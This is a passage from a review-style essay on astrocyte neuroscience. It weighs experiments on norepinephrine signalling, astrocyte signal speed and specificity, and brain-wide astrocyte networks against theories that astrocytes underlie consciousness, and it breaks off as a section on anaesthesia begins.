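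The theory's breadth is also its main weakness. It allows the same trigger to lead to different outputs in different places, and the same output to have different effects. Murphy-Royal and colleagues count this as a strength because it accommodates conflicting results, such as norepinephrine releasing D-serine in the spinal cord but ATP in the cortex. However, a theory that allows any combination is hard to refute. One of its more specific claims, that signals such as norepinephrine affect neurons largely through astrocytes, is easier to test.

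Astrocytes are slow, which can help them regulate brain states. In *Astrocytes as a mechanism for contextually-guided network dynamics and function* (2024), Gong, Pasqualetti and colleagues, including Ching and Papouin, simulated two neurons and an astrocyte whose activity changed a hundred times more slowly than theirs. The neurons settled into a steady pattern of activity, and the gradual change in the astrocyte then moved them into another. Because the researchers built this slow influence into the model, the simulation shows that the mechanism could work but not that brains use it.

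### A relay in fly larvae

Early evidence that astrocytes relay such signals came from fruit fly larvae. Flies use octopamine and tyramine much as vertebrates use norepinephrine. In 2016 Zhiguo Ma, Marc Freeman and colleagues reported that both chemicals activate a receptor on astrocytes, causing calcium to enter the cell through a channel called Water witch. The astrocytes then release a substance that makes nearby dopamine-producing neurons less active.

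*TrpML-mediated astrocyte microdomain Ca2+ transients regulate astrocyte–tracheal interactions* reports that removing either the receptor or the channel from astrocytes alone stopped octopamine and tyramine from silencing the dopamine neurons. The larvae also responded abnormally to chemicals and touch. So in these larvae, at least, neurons that release octopamine and tyramine affect the dopamine neurons through astrocytes.

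Ma's team was less certain about what the astrocytes release. The review *More Than Mortar* calls it "potentially ATP", which would act on the dopamine neurons through their adenosine receptors. Zebrafish research has since provided much better evidence for this step.

### Fish that give up

Zebrafish larvae instinctively swim along with a moving scene, which helps them hold their position in a current. To study this, researchers hold a larva still in a gel with its tail free and project moving stripes beneath it. Normally, each time the larva flicks its tail, the stripes shift as if it had swum forward. The experimenters then turn off this feedback, so that flicking its tail no longer moves the stripes. The fish struggles harder for a while, then stops swimming for tens of seconds.

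In 2019 Yu Mu, Ahrens and colleagues traced this behaviour to norepinephrine neurons in the hindbrain that respond to failed attempts to swim. With each failure, calcium builds up in radial astroglia, cells that resemble mammalian astrocytes. According to the review *From Synapses to Circuits, Astrocytes Regulate Behavior*, these cells then activate GABA-releasing neurons that stop the swimming.

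When the team disabled the astroglia, the fish no longer gave up, and activating the cells made the fish stop swimming. Janelia reports that normal fish rarely pause, whereas fish with overactive astroglia were passive more than half the time. The astroglia seem to add up failures over time, which is a more specific function than supplying neurons with nutrients.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how the astroglia influence the neurons. This was one of the three papers on norepinephrine and astrocytes that *Science* published in May 2025. The team used drugs to block one step at a time, and compared the effects on the initial struggle and on giving up:

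| What the drug blocked | Treated / control fish | Struggling | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta receptors for norepinephrine | 15 / 16 | Weaker, *p* = 0.001 | No significant change overall |
| Alpha-1 receptors for norepinephrine, which raise astroglial calcium | 14 / 16 | No significant change | Less, *p* = 0.0006 |
| Receptors for ATP | 14 / 14 | Not reported | Not reduced |
| An enzyme that helps convert ATP to adenosine | 16 / 16 | Not reported | Less, *p* = 0.0008 |
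| Adenosine receptors, using caffeine | 16 / 15 | No significant change, *p* = 0.22 | Less, *p* = 0.02 |

Norepinephrine therefore has two effects. It quickly makes the fish swim harder, an effect that apparently doesn't depend on astroglial calcium. More slowly, it causes astroglia to release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert to adenosine. The adenosine activates a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. Chen and colleagues compare this to a common arrangement in neural circuits, in which one signal excites a cell directly and then inhibits it indirectly.

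Several results suggest that the ATP came from astroglia rather than neurons. ATP rose after astroglial calcium did, and every astroglial calcium event came with a rise in ATP, while neuronal activity didn't reliably predict one. The team also bred fish whose astroglia carried an extra pump to remove calcium. In these fish, futile swimming raised ATP much less (five fish against four controls, *p* = 0.004), and they spent less time passive. A drug that activates alpha-1 receptors still raised ATP when neuronal firing was blocked.

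Some of these groups were very small, and drugs can have unintended effects. Caffeine didn't fully block the response of the swim-suppressing neurons, so there may be another route. Other regions might also have contributed when the team showed that astroglia can drive those neurons, because the team activated astroglia across large parts of the brain. But the experiments with drugs, the added pump and direct activation of astroglia all lead to the same conclusion, and they have different weaknesses.

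### Norepinephrine at mouse synapses

In the second *Science* paper, first released as the preprint *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Papouin's laboratory tested the idea in mice. Norepinephrine was already well known to weaken excitatory synapses in the hippocampus by making the sending neurons less likely to release transmitter. For decades, most researchers assumed that it did this by binding to receptors on neurons.

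The team first confirmed the effect in brain slices from adult mice. They added norepinephrine to some slices and, in others, used light to activate the nerve fibres that naturally release it. Even at one flash a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds, then recovered within two minutes after the flashes stopped. Using drugs, the team found that the effect depended on one type of norepinephrine receptor, alpha-1A, which both neurons and astrocytes can have.

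Next they used a virus to delete the gene for that receptor from one type of cell at a time. When they targeted neurons, the virus reached almost nine in ten on both sides of the synapses, but norepinephrine weakened the synapses as much as before. When they targeted astrocytes, the virus reached about three-quarters of them, and the effect disappeared completely, along with the astrocytes' calcium response to norepinephrine.

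However, the virus may not have deleted the gene in every cell it reached. In DNA tests, neurons that had received the virus had only 46 percent less of the intact gene than other cells, and the astrocytes had 37 percent less. The neurons might therefore have kept enough receptors to respond normally. But the apparently smaller loss in astrocytes abolished the effect, which suggests that the tests underestimate how much of the gene was gone.

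The team also suppressed astrocyte calcium in three other ways. One reduced the calcium response by 75 percent, and norepinephrine then weakened synapses by only about 5 percent, a fifth of its usual effect. Lefton and colleagues think the remaining calcium response caused this weakening, but allow that 20 to 30 percent of norepinephrine's effect might come from its direct action on neurons. The gene deletion favours their first explanation.

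As in the fish, the signal from astrocytes to neurons was ATP that had turned into adenosine. An enzyme that destroys adenosine prevented norepinephrine from weakening the synapses, and norepinephrine had no effect in slices from mice that couldn't carry out the last step of the conversion. Adenosine added directly to those slices still weakened the synapses as usual.

These experiments avoid one problem with the IP3R2 knockout mice, because the astrocytes lost their receptors in adulthood, after the brain had developed normally. But the experiments used slices of hippocampus rather than awake animals, and they measured only one effect of norepinephrine at one kind of synapse. The fish results suggest that other effects, such as the initial burst of effort, don't need astrocytes.

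### Astrocytes that respond only after arousal

In the third paper, Freeman's laboratory found that arousal also changes which signals astrocytes respond to. An earlier version, *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), describes experiments on the nerve cord of fly larvae, the equivalent of the spinal cord. The team blocked nerve impulses so that any response had to come directly from the astrocytes.

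Tyramine and octopamine raised calcium in astrocytes throughout the nerve cord. Dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA had no effect by themselves, even with dopamine at ten times the usual dose. But about three minutes after a dose of tyramine, the same astrocytes responded to all four. The researchers call this gating. For dopamine, gating took about a minute to begin, because tyramine works by keeping more dopamine receptors on the astrocyte's surface.

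Gating can reverse the effect of a transmitter on neurons. Dopamine normally reduced the activity of the larva's dopamine neurons. After the team added a drug that keeps receptors on the cell surface, dopamine increased the neurons' activity instead, unless the astrocytes lacked the dopamine receptor. The team used the drug in place of tyramine, so the experiment doesn't directly show that natural arousal has the same effect.

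The researchers also turned larvae onto their backs, which startles them, and timed how long they took to roll over. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked the dopamine receptor were slower (*p* = 0.003), although they crawled normally. When the researchers reduced a protein that removes the receptor from the cell surface in other larvae, those larvae rolled over faster, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

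After exposure to norepinephrine, cultured rat astrocytes also responded to doses of dopamine and glutamate that had previously done nothing, but the result for acetylcholine wasn't significant. Guttenplan and colleagues don't yet know whether gating in mammals works like a switch, as it seems to in flies, or only makes astrocytes more sensitive. If gating also occurs in living mammals, it might help explain why laboratories have disagreed about whether astrocytes respond to glutamate. Astrocytes from an aroused animal might respond to a transmitter that those from a calm animal don't respond to.

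This experiment also makes calcium images harder to interpret. The team gave astrocytes an artificial channel that raised calcium about as much as tyramine did, but the cells did not become sensitive to other transmitters. Similar calcium signals can therefore have different consequences, depending on what else is happening inside the cell. This is a problem for Pereira's proposal that the size of a calcium signal determines whether an experience feels good or bad.

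### Remaining doubts and later work

Both whole-animal results come from larvae, and the adult evidence comes mainly from slices. This matters because gliotransmission may become rarer with age. The 2025 study of IP3R2 in running mice helps fill this gap.

Researchers also disagree about how much ATP astrocytes release. In 2012 Ditte Lovatt and colleagues concluded that the adenosine that limits excitation at some synapses comes from neurons rather than from ATP released by astrocytes. Chen and Lefton make a strong case that astrocytes are the source when they respond to norepinephrine, but neurons could still be the source in other circumstances.

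Later work connected the zebrafish circuit to another kind of state. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, researchers lowered the oxygen in the water, which changed the activity of neurons and astroglia across the brain and how often the fish swam. When they destroyed the norepinephrine neurons that take part in giving up, nearly all of the change in rapid brain activity disappeared, and the change in swimming was much smaller. Destroying these neurons also removes their direct effects on other neurons, so this step alone doesn't show how much of the response depends on astroglia.

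A fourth study from 2025, published in *Nature*, concerned a state that lasts for weeks. The Transmitter reports that Michael Wheeler's group at Harvard restrained mice for six hours a day over 18 days, which made them freeze more during fear conditioning. Immune cells gathered in the membranes around the brain, and some astrocytes in the amygdala made less of a receptor called EGFR. Blocking the immune cells reduced the fear and restored EGFR to normal. But the team studied only male mice, and anonymous critics suggested that some of the supposed astrocytes were neurons or mixtures of cells. Wheeler replies that several independent methods support his conclusions. This study is weaker evidence for the regulatory view than the work on norepinephrine, because it is less clear which cells were involved.

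### What the results mean for the debate about experience

Chen, Lefton, Guttenplan, Murphy-Royal and their colleagues make no claim about experience in these papers. When they say a fish has given up, they mean it has stopped swimming, and nobody knows whether a larval zebrafish feels anything like frustration.

The results weaken the view that astrocytes only feed neurons and clean up after them. They also count against Fiacco and McCarthy's doubt that gliotransmission matters under normal conditions. In the fish, futile swimming was enough to trigger ATP release, and suppressing that release changed their behavior. Astrocytes therefore belong in any account of how brains change state, probably including the changes between sleep and waking. A wiring diagram would not show this influence because the ATP and adenosine spread through the fluid between cells.

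Even so, astrocytes produced these effects by changing what neurons did. In the fish, norepinephrine neurons began the sequence, and other neurons ended it by suppressing swimming. These experiments suggest that astrocytes can affect the whole brain, but only by acting on neurons, so the Quanta Magazine headline that astrocytes turn out to be "in charge" goes too far.

The caffeine experiment is especially relevant to Robertson's theory because the fish's behaviour depended on their neurons' response to adenosine, even when the astroglia were fully active. Caffeine didn't reduce the astroglia's calcium signals or their release of ATP, but the fish gave up less because their neurons couldn't respond normally to the adenosine. Mouse synapses responded normally to adenosine when the astrocytes no longer responded to norepinephrine, which suggests that another source of adenosine could replace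 the astrocytes at this step.

The adjustment of neurons already explains why astrocytes' signals exist and what they do, so these studies give no reason to add experience to the explanation. Robertson could still say that astrocytes have experiences as well as adjusting neurons, and the studies don't rule that out.

The results help Pereira more, because they support his claim that astrocytes influence mood and motivation, which the person on the dark street would feel as fear. But astrocytes could have this influence just by changing the activity of the neurons that produce the fear.

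## Whether astrocyte signals are fast and specific enough to carry perception

A signal that takes seconds to build up can keep someone tense on a dark street, because the tension lasts for minutes, but perception changes much faster. Someone reading moves their eyes about four times a second and sees different words each time. To carry that experience, a signal in astrocytes would have to start within a few hundred milliseconds, change as quickly as the view does, and contain enough detail to distinguish words.

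Robertson places the whole experience in the astrocyte network, so his theory needs astrocyte signals to be both fast and specific. Pereira attributes the content of experience to neurons and only the feeling to astrocytes, but he also thinks astrocytes combine a scene into one pattern within about two seconds, so his theory still needs some speed and specificity.

### Slow waves and fast local signals

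In many measurements, astrocytes respond well after neurons. In *Versatile Surface Electrodes for Combined Electrophysiology and Two-Photon Imaging*, researchers electrically stimulated the cortex of mice. Calcium in astrocytes started to rise 1.6 to 2.6 seconds after the stimulation began and peaked at 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, after it had ended. Calcium peaked at 2 to 2.5 seconds in the cell bodies of neurons, and at 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in the mesh of fine fibres around them. *Astrocytes modulate sensory-evoked neuronal network activity* reports the same order for touch. Stimulating an animal's hind paw quickly changed the electrical activity of its cortex, and astrocyte calcium rose later. During reading, the eyes would move to six to ten more groups of words before a signal this slow began, and to a dozen others before it ended.

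However, large signals are the easiest to see, and researchers found faster ones when they looked for them. The 2013 study *Rapid stimulus-evoked astrocyte Ca2+ elevations and hemodynamic responses in mouse somatosensory cortex* reported brief, rapid calcium rises in a large proportion of astrocytes, but detecting them took a signal-enhancing analysis. In *Cortical Circuit Activity Evokes Rapid Astrocyte Calcium Signals on a Similar Timescale* (2018), Stobart, Ferrari and colleagues gave neurons and astrocytes different calcium indicators and imaged both at once while moving the whiskers of awake mice. Some astrocyte branches and endfeet responded about 120 milliseconds after the neurons.

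Robertson overstates the case in writing that the fine branches of astrocytes and neurons respond with the same latency, but 120 milliseconds still falls within the time that perception takes. The fast signals also seem to come from nearby synapses. According to ZNZ News' *Fast signaling stars of the brain*, they persisted when researchers blocked acetylcholine, serotonin and norepinephrine, and in mice without IP3R2, the channel behind the large calcium waves.

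A master's thesis from Stobart's laboratory, *Astroglial NMDA receptor signaling mediates fast calcium microdomains* (Ahmadpour, 2022), suggests how fast astrocyte signals arise. Ahmadpour reduced the number of NMDA receptors on astrocytes in the whisker area of mouse cortex. These receptors let calcium directly into the cell, without the chain of reactions that releases it from internal stores. After the reduction, astrocytes produced fewer fast and delayed signals when the whiskers moved. Nearby neurons also responded less, and the mice became worse at telling sensory stimuli apart. Astrocytes may therefore affect perception quickly, but the result fits the regulatory view at least as well as Robertson's, since the neurons' responses changed too.

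Pereira needs signals of this kind to explain how people become aware of a sight within about 300 milliseconds, before the calcium wave he proposes has formed. But each signal occupies only a small part of one cell. Both theories require the parts of a scene to be brought together, so something would have to pass between distant astrocytes within that time.

### Two cultures joined by astrocytes

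Long-distance signaling by astrocytes is hard to test in an intact brain because neurons connect many of the same places. Hastings, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore built a device in which only astrocytes connected two separate groups of neurons (*Electrophysiological In Vitro Study of Long‐Range Signal Transmission by Astrocytic Networks*).

Researchers grew lab-made human neurons together with rat astrocytes in two wells about 8 millimetres apart. Nine electrodes in the floor of each well detected the neurons' firing. A barrier at least 2 millimetres high and wide kept nerve fibres from growing between the wells. After three weeks, the team laid a gel packed with rat astrocytes over both wells and the barrier, and gave these astrocytes a week to connect. They then stimulated one well with ten short bursts of current over two seconds, and compared the firing in the other well with its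 average over the previous five minutes. They repeated this up to five times on each of four devices.

Firing rose sharply in the stimulated well, as expected, and rose much less in the well across the bridge. The table gives the results for the 30 seconds after stimulation, including the controls.

| Where the team recorded | Electrodes | *p* for a change in firing |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated well with neurons and astrocytes | 218 | 0.0000004 |
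| Neurons across an astrocyte bridge from a stimulated well | 79 | 0.008 |
| Neurons across a gel without cells, from a stimulated well without cells | 126 | 0.36 |
| Stimulated well without cells | 121 | 0.13 |
| Neurons across an astrocyte bridge from stimulated astrocytes alone | 12 | 0.76 |

Some other explanations for the result are unlikely. The current itself apparently didn't travel through the gel, because neurons across a gel without cells showed no significant change. The team stained the bridges afterwards and found no nerve fibres above the barrier. Transmitter molecules drifting from one well to the other would have arrived far too late, since a small molecule needs about half a day to diffuse 8 millimetres.

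The evidence for the effect is thin. In each bridged well, only a small to medium share of the electrodes picked up a change. The statistical test counted all 79 electrodes as separate observations, although they came from only four devices and electrodes in the same well record from connected cells, so *p* = 0.008 understates the uncertainty. Hastings and colleagues also chose the 30-second window after seeing that the change was largest there. Their control with a cell-free gel had no cells in the stimulated well either. A closer comparison would have used a gel without astrocytes to join a stimulated well full of neurons to another well.

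If the effect is real, astrocytes can alter the firing of neurons several millimetres away without any nerve fibres between them. That would be important whether or not it bears on conscious experience. Hastings and colleagues say Robertson's hypothesis is close to their own view of astrocyte networks, but add that it has been difficult to test and that cultures like theirs cannot model the complexities of consciousness.

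### From 8 millimetres to a whole brain

Firing across the bridge tended to increase just after the stimulation ended and again two to three seconds later. From this, Hastings and colleagues estimated that the signal took between 0.5 and 3 seconds to cross, which gives a speed of 2.7 to 16 millimetres per second. If the signal started when the stimulation began, two seconds earlier, the speed was only 1.6 to 3.2 millimetres per second.

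A human brain is roughly 150 millimetres from front to back. The table shows how long each signal would take to travel that distance and how far it would get in 300 milliseconds. For comparison, it includes an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's impulses, with a moderate speed of 5 metres per second.

| Signal | Speed | Time to travel 150 mm | Distance in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium waves in the team's astrocyte cultures | 40 to 70 micrometres per second | 36 to 63 minutes | About 0.01 to 0.02 mm |
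| Bridge signal, timed from the start of stimulation | 1.6 to 3.2 mm per second | 47 to 94 seconds | 0.5 to 1 mm |
| Bridge signal, timed from the end of stimulation | 2.7 to 16 mm per second | 9 to 56 seconds | 0.8 to 4.8 mm |
| Impulse in an axon | 5 metres per second | 30 milliseconds | 1.5 metres |

Robertson cites the bridge experiment as evidence that electrical signals cross the astrocyte network about as fast as they cross networks of neurons, and so could spread an experience through the cortex within hundreds of milliseconds. The figures don't support this. To travel the 150 millimetres to the far end of the brain in 300 milliseconds, a signal would have to move at 500 millimetres per second, about 30 times the fastest estimate from the experiment. At the speeds Hastings and colleagues estimated, the trip would take at least about nine seconds.

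The experiment also didn't establish that the signal was electrical, because the electrodes detected impulses in the neurons at the far end, not voltage changes in the bridge. Ordinary calcium waves were too slow to explain it, as they would have taken two to three minutes to cross. Hastings and colleagues suggest that the speed might be explained by finer calcium signals in the branches, which their dyes couldn't reliably detect, or by some other mechanism such as electrical coupling. Blocking either one in the bridge would help show whether it carried the signal.

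Cultured rat astrocytes may not be a good guide to the human brain. Calcium waves travelled three times as fast through human astrocytes in Han's mice, and Hastings and colleagues cite a more than fivefold increase. But a fivefold increase would only shorten the journey from 36–63 minutes to 7–13 minutes.

Robertson could argue that voltage changes pass through gap junctions in milliseconds, and so might travel much faster than whatever crossed the bridge. They do start quickly, but they shrink as they spread because charge leaks out and divides among the coupled cells. An axon avoids this by regenerating the impulse along its length, which astrocytes can't do.

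A model offers one way around this. Janjic, Solev and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane voltage multistability in coupled glial cells*, simulated a row of astrocytes joined by gap junctions whose conductance depends on voltage. The simulated cells couldn't fire impulses, but under some conditions a voltage disturbance could spread along the row. Janjic and colleagues treat a nearly uniform voltage as normal and present this spread as a possible instability, which they hope will prompt research on disease.

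Pereira answers the problem of speed differently. In his "carousel effect", synchronised neurons trigger calcium rises in many places at once, so no signal has to travel the length of the brain. Calcium can rise like this. Slezak, Kandler and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Distinct Mechanisms for Visual and Motor-Related Astrocyte Responses in Mouse Visual Cortex* that when a mouse starts to run, calcium rises simultaneously in astrocytes across the visual cortex and surrounding areas.

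This explains how astrocytes could start together, but not how they combine what they receive. In Pereira's theory, the separate calcium rises then merge through gap junctions, so a signal must travel between astrocytes in the roughly one second the wave has to form. At the speeds Hastings and colleagues measured, calcium would move 40 to 70 micrometres in that time, roughly the width of one rodent astrocyte and at most half the width of a human one. Even waves five times faster would cross only one to three human astrocytes. Distant astrocytes could be active at the same moment without affecting one another, linked only by the neurons that triggered them.

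### One voltage for the whole network

Even a fast signal would help neither theory much unless it could carry detail. Robertson relies on the network's nearly uniform voltage, or isopotentiality, for which there is good evidence.

The experiments work because an astrocyte's voltage depends almost entirely on potassium. As *Approaches to Study Gap Junctional Coupling* explains, a researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to one astrocyte and lets the pipette solution replace the fluid inside the cell. If the solution contains sodium instead of potassium, the voltage of an isolated astrocyte should shift from about -80 millivolts to about zero. If the astrocyte is part of a connected network, its neighbours keep its voltage near normal by passing charge through gap junctions. Researchers demonstrated this in 2016, and others soon confirmed it in astrocyte networks elsewhere in the nervous system.

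Neighbouring astrocytes can keep their voltage uniform because they are so well connected. Janjic and colleagues put the average at seven to ten immediate neighbours per astrocyte, and use an estimate of 2,000 gap junction channels between two connected cells. The voltage stays uniform only while those channels are open. *Ca2+-dependent rapid uncoupling of astrocytes upon brief metabolic stress* uses this dependence to measure how far astrocytes in mouse cortex, which normally rest at about -88 millivolts, disconnect when their energy supply fails.

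A shared voltage helps astrocytes maintain the brain's chemistry. When an astrocyte absorbs potassium, its voltage becomes less negative, which would soon stop more potassium from entering. If its neighbours keep its voltage down, it can go on absorbing. *Epileptiform Neuronal Discharges Impair Astrocyte Syncytial Isopotentiality in Acute Hippocampal Slices* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes this shared voltage, or isopotentiality, as coordinating astrocytes so that they regulate that chemistry efficiently.

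Because the shared voltage has only one value at a time, any detail about a scene would have to lie in how that value changes. A single voltage can carry a lot of detail if it changes quickly, as when a radio plays orchestral music, but astrocyte voltages change slowly. Janjic and colleagues give up to 10 milliseconds as a typical time for an astrocyte's membrane to charge, which allows about 30 successive values in 300 milliseconds. They also note that astrocyte voltages shift by no more than 15 to 20 millivolts, even in seizures. If the network could distinguish 100 levels within that range, which is a generous assumption, it could carry about 200 bits in 300 milliseconds. That is equivalent to 25 characters of plain text, and a glance at a garden seems to contain far more.

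Voltage is not perfectly uniform across an astrocyte, though. *Astrocyte heterogeneity and interactions with local neural circuits* describes experiments with voltage sensors that suggest large, rapid voltage changes confined to the fine branches near active synapses. Different neuronal pathways produced these changes in different places. The changes come from the potassium that neurons release and from the transporters that take up glutamate. While they last, the astrocyte clears glutamate more slowly, which strengthens transmission to nearby neurons.

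Robertson might propose that these local voltages supply the contents of experience and the common voltage supplies its unity. But a common voltage is something like an average. The average temperature of a house rises when someone heats the kitchen or the bedroom, and you can't tell which from the average alone. Similarly, the common voltage could change when something changed in the visual cortex without indicating what had changed, so it couldn't join the red of the tomato to its shape.

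### Astrocytes that respond to particular sights

Calcium signals are more promising carriers of detail because they differ from cell to cell. The best-known evidence is from 2008, when James Schummers, Hongbo Yu and Mriganka Sur imaged calcium in the visual cortex of ferrets. Alzforum reports that each astrocyte had its own receptive field, the part of the view to which it responded. Like neurons in the visual cortex, the astrocytes were also sharply tuned, so one might respond to stripes at one angle but not another. They responded a few seconds later than the neurons around them.

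Tuning is harder to study in mice because light alone seldom activates their astrocytes. Slezak and colleagues looked for it in mice that ran on a treadmill while a checkered bar moved slowly across a screen. As the bar moved, a patch of astrocyte activity moved across the cortex in step with it. The map was smooth enough for the researchers to read the bar's position from the timing of the calcium peaks. They infer that each astrocyte produced its own response, rather than receiving calcium passively through gap junctions.

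The astrocyte responses depended heavily on the animal's state. When the mouse stood still, astrocyte activity during the visual display barely differed from its level beforehand. In running mice, the size of the response correlated with how much the pupil widened, a sign of arousal (0.56), but hardly at all with running speed (0.09).

The team then gave mice a toxin that reduces norepinephrine. The strongest responses to running fell from 11.8 to 1.3 percent above the starting brightness, and those to the bar fell from 15.9 to 4.7 percent. Slezak and colleagues call the effect on the visual responses mild, which seems too weak a word for a 70 percent drop, but the map remained. So norepinephrine strengthens the visual signal, and something else, probably glutamate from local neurons, supplies the visual information.

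This creates a problem for the idea that astrocyte calcium carries what an animal sees. Mice can see while standing still, and experimenters routinely train motionless mice to discriminate visual patterns. If visual experience depended on these calcium signals, mice should be almost blind until they start to run. Signals in the finest branches may continue while the mouse is still, and this imaging might have missed them, but the orderly layout of the recorded signals, called a retinotopic map, can't be necessary for sight.

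According to Slezak and colleagues, the ferrets were under anaesthesia, so their astrocytes had strong tuned responses when the animals presumably saw nothing. Many neurons also continue to respond to visual stimuli under anaesthesia. Tuned activity is therefore not enough for experience in either kind of cell, and finding it in astrocytes is no special reason to think experience occurs there.

Slezak and colleagues suggest why the species differ. In ferrets, neurons that prefer the same angle sit together in columns, so most of the neurons in one astrocyte's territory fire together when stripes at that angle appear. In mice, neurons with different preferences are mixed together, so only some of the neurons around an astrocyte fire. Mouse neurons also fire at about a third of the ferret rate. Human visual cortex has columns, so human astrocytes may resemble the ferret's more closely. On this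 explanation, an astrocyte is only as selective as the neurons around it are as a group, and pooling their signals can lose detail about the stimulus but can't add any.

In *Ca2+-modulated photoactivatable imaging reveals neuron-astrocyte glutamatergic circuitries within the nucleus accumbens*, Serra, Esparza and colleagues (2022) used light to stimulate nerve fibres from three areas that send signals to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Each source evoked its own pattern of astrocyte responses. When the team stimulated several sources together, the response was not the sum of the separate responses.

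Astrocyte signals can also carry some information about which transmitter arrived. In *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*, researchers briefly delivered glutamate or GABA to a small part of one astrocyte. Calcium activity changed in the surrounding network, well beyond the stimulated cell, and the activity that spread differed between the two transmitters. The change lasted for minutes. A network could use such a signal to track how active its surroundings have recently been, but what a person perceives can change many times before the signal fades.

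### Astrocytes linked to particular memories

Slow signals are less of a drawback for memory than for perception, and evidence for specific astrocyte activity in memory has grown quickly. In 2024 Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues reported that astrocytes, like neurons, form groups linked to particular memories. They marked the hippocampal astrocytes that switched on a particular gene while mice learned to fear a place where they were shocked. When the researchers later activated those astrocytes in a harmless place, the mice froze as if they remembered the shocks.

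In 2025 Ken-ichi Dewa, Jun Nagai and colleagues described a slower process. After a frightening event, some astrocytes made more receptors for norepinephrine over the following days. Recalling the event then activated these astrocytes, which helped stabilise the memory.

These experiments link particular astrocytes to particular memories, and the 2024 experiment does so through intervention as well as observation. But the astrocytes in that experiment also excited the neurons that belonged to the memory, so they could have triggered recall by reactivating the memory trace in those neurons, without storing the memory themselves.

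Hunterton (2026), in *Your brain's support cells keep their own time*, describes a newer study that looked at the order in which astrocytes became active as well as which ones did. Ryan Senne, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at Boston University used tiny head-mounted microscopes to watch hippocampal astrocytes in 14 mice over several days. On the first day, each mouse spent about five and a half minutes in a chamber and received four brief shocks. After each shock, astrocytes reached their calcium peaks at different times, in a reliable order. Most peaks came within a few seconds, and the whole sequence took tens of seconds. Some hippocampal neurons, known as time cells, also fire in a fixed order during an experience.

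Similar sequences appeared again when the mice returned to the same chamber and received no shocks, but not when they were in an unfamiliar chamber. Robertson and Pereira would both welcome this kind of specificity, because a pattern across many astrocytes distinguished one place from another.

Mice froze slightly less during a sequence, although freezing is the usual sign that a mouse remembers something frightening. If the sequences carried the fear itself, as Pereira's theory might suggest, one would expect more freezing. The sequences seemed to accompany changes from one behaviour to another.

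Hunterton also points out that nobody blocked the sequences to see whether the memory was impaired, so neurons may have been driving the astrocytes. A sequence that takes tens of seconds could record roughly when something happened, but it is too slow to be the experience of a brief shock.

### Long-range networks

The connections between astrocytes are also selective. Older methods couldn't reveal this because researchers cut a slice of brain, which damaged the network, then injected dye and watched it spread for less than an hour. Melissa Cooper, Shane Liddelow, Moses Chao and colleagues at New York University instead traced astrocyte networks through whole mouse brains, and published the maps in *Nature* in April 2026.

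According to The Transmitter's *Astrocyte networks span large swaths of brain*, Cooper used a virus to attach an enzyme to the main gap junction protein in the astrocytes of one region. For a week, the mice drank water containing the vitamin biotin, which the enzyme attached to molecules passing through the junctions. The team then killed the mice, stained the biotin and made the brains transparent, so that they could trace the labelled molecules from cell to cell under a microscope.

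Each starting region had its own network. Some networks stayed in one hemisphere and others reached both, and some linked regions that neurons were not known to connect. NYU Langone Health's *Discovery Offers New View of How the Brain Communicates* (2026) reports that the networks largely disappeared in mice whose astrocytes lacked gap junctions, so the labelled molecules had evidently travelled through those channels. Experience also changed the networks. The Transmitter's *The silent majority* reports that when the team trimmed a mouse's whiskers for several weeks, the network from the whisker area shrank by about half and connected to different parts of the cortex.

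Some of this could support Robertson's view. Until now, he had little direct evidence that astrocytes link distant areas in a living brain, and these links include areas that neurons don't connect. But the maps look more like a set of separate routes than one continuous medium. If experience is unified because all astrocytes belong to the same network, the network's selectivity needs explaining. A more modest theory could make the testable prediction that people experience two features together only when astrocytes link the areas that process them.

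The labelling also took a week, so it doesn't show speed, and it tracks molecules rather than signals. The researchers mostly discuss the networks as a way to move supplies. In *Large networks of support cells in the brain* (Viciano, 2026), study co-author Aiman Saab of the University of Zurich suggests that the networks might be "a kind of backup system" that moves useful molecules to areas whose local energy supply has failed. Cooper had earlier found that astrocytes in mice with a glaucoma-like disease move resources from a healthy optic nerve to a damaged one.

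There are also doubts about the maps. When the work was a preprint, Ciaran Murphy-Royal, who proposed contextual guidance, told The Transmitter that the team should check whether the networks look larger when mice drink the biotin for longer. Anna Orr of Weill Cornell Medicine wanted evidence that the virus hadn't reached the distant cells directly, since infected cells would make their own label. Liddelow notes that nobody knows yet whether human astrocytes connect the same regions.

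The mice without astrocyte gap junctions may matter more to Robertson's theory than the maps do, because he locates experience in those junctions. Earlier work had shown that such mice reach adulthood and explore their cages, although they have trouble with coordination and with learning where things are. Poor upkeep of the neurons could explain those problems. But if Robertson is right, the mice should be unconscious, and their exploring suggests they are not.

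## What anaesthesia and sleep show about astrocytes

Because general anaesthesia and sleep are reversible, researchers can also look for the basis of consciousness by comparing the same brain when it is conscious and when it is not. If astrocytes matter to consciousness, their signals should change as it fades, and altering those signals should bring on unconsciousness sooner or later than usual.

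Experiments in rodents have confirmed both predictions. The results are harder to interpret, because anaesthesia and sleep change almost everything else in the brain too. Anaesthesia and sleep also mainly change the level of consciousness, so studying them reveals little about what gives an experience its content.

Mice can't report whether they are conscious, so researchers usually put a mouse on its back and see whether it turns over. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Parabrachial nucleus astrocytes regulate wakefulness and isoflurane anesthesia in mice*, call the loss and return of this righting reflex "surrogate indicators" of entering and emerging from anaesthesia in humans. The reflex is an imperfect measure of consciousness, because animals can still right themselves after their cortex has been removed, and a conscious animal that couldn't move would fail the test.

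### Three anaesthetics that suppress astrocyte signals

The study most often cited for a role of astrocytes in consciousness is a 2012 paper by Alexander Thrane, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues. They imaged astrocytes in the cortex of awake, head-restrained mice and compared them with astrocytes in mice anaesthetised with urethane, inhaled isoflurane, or ketamine combined with the sedative xylazine.

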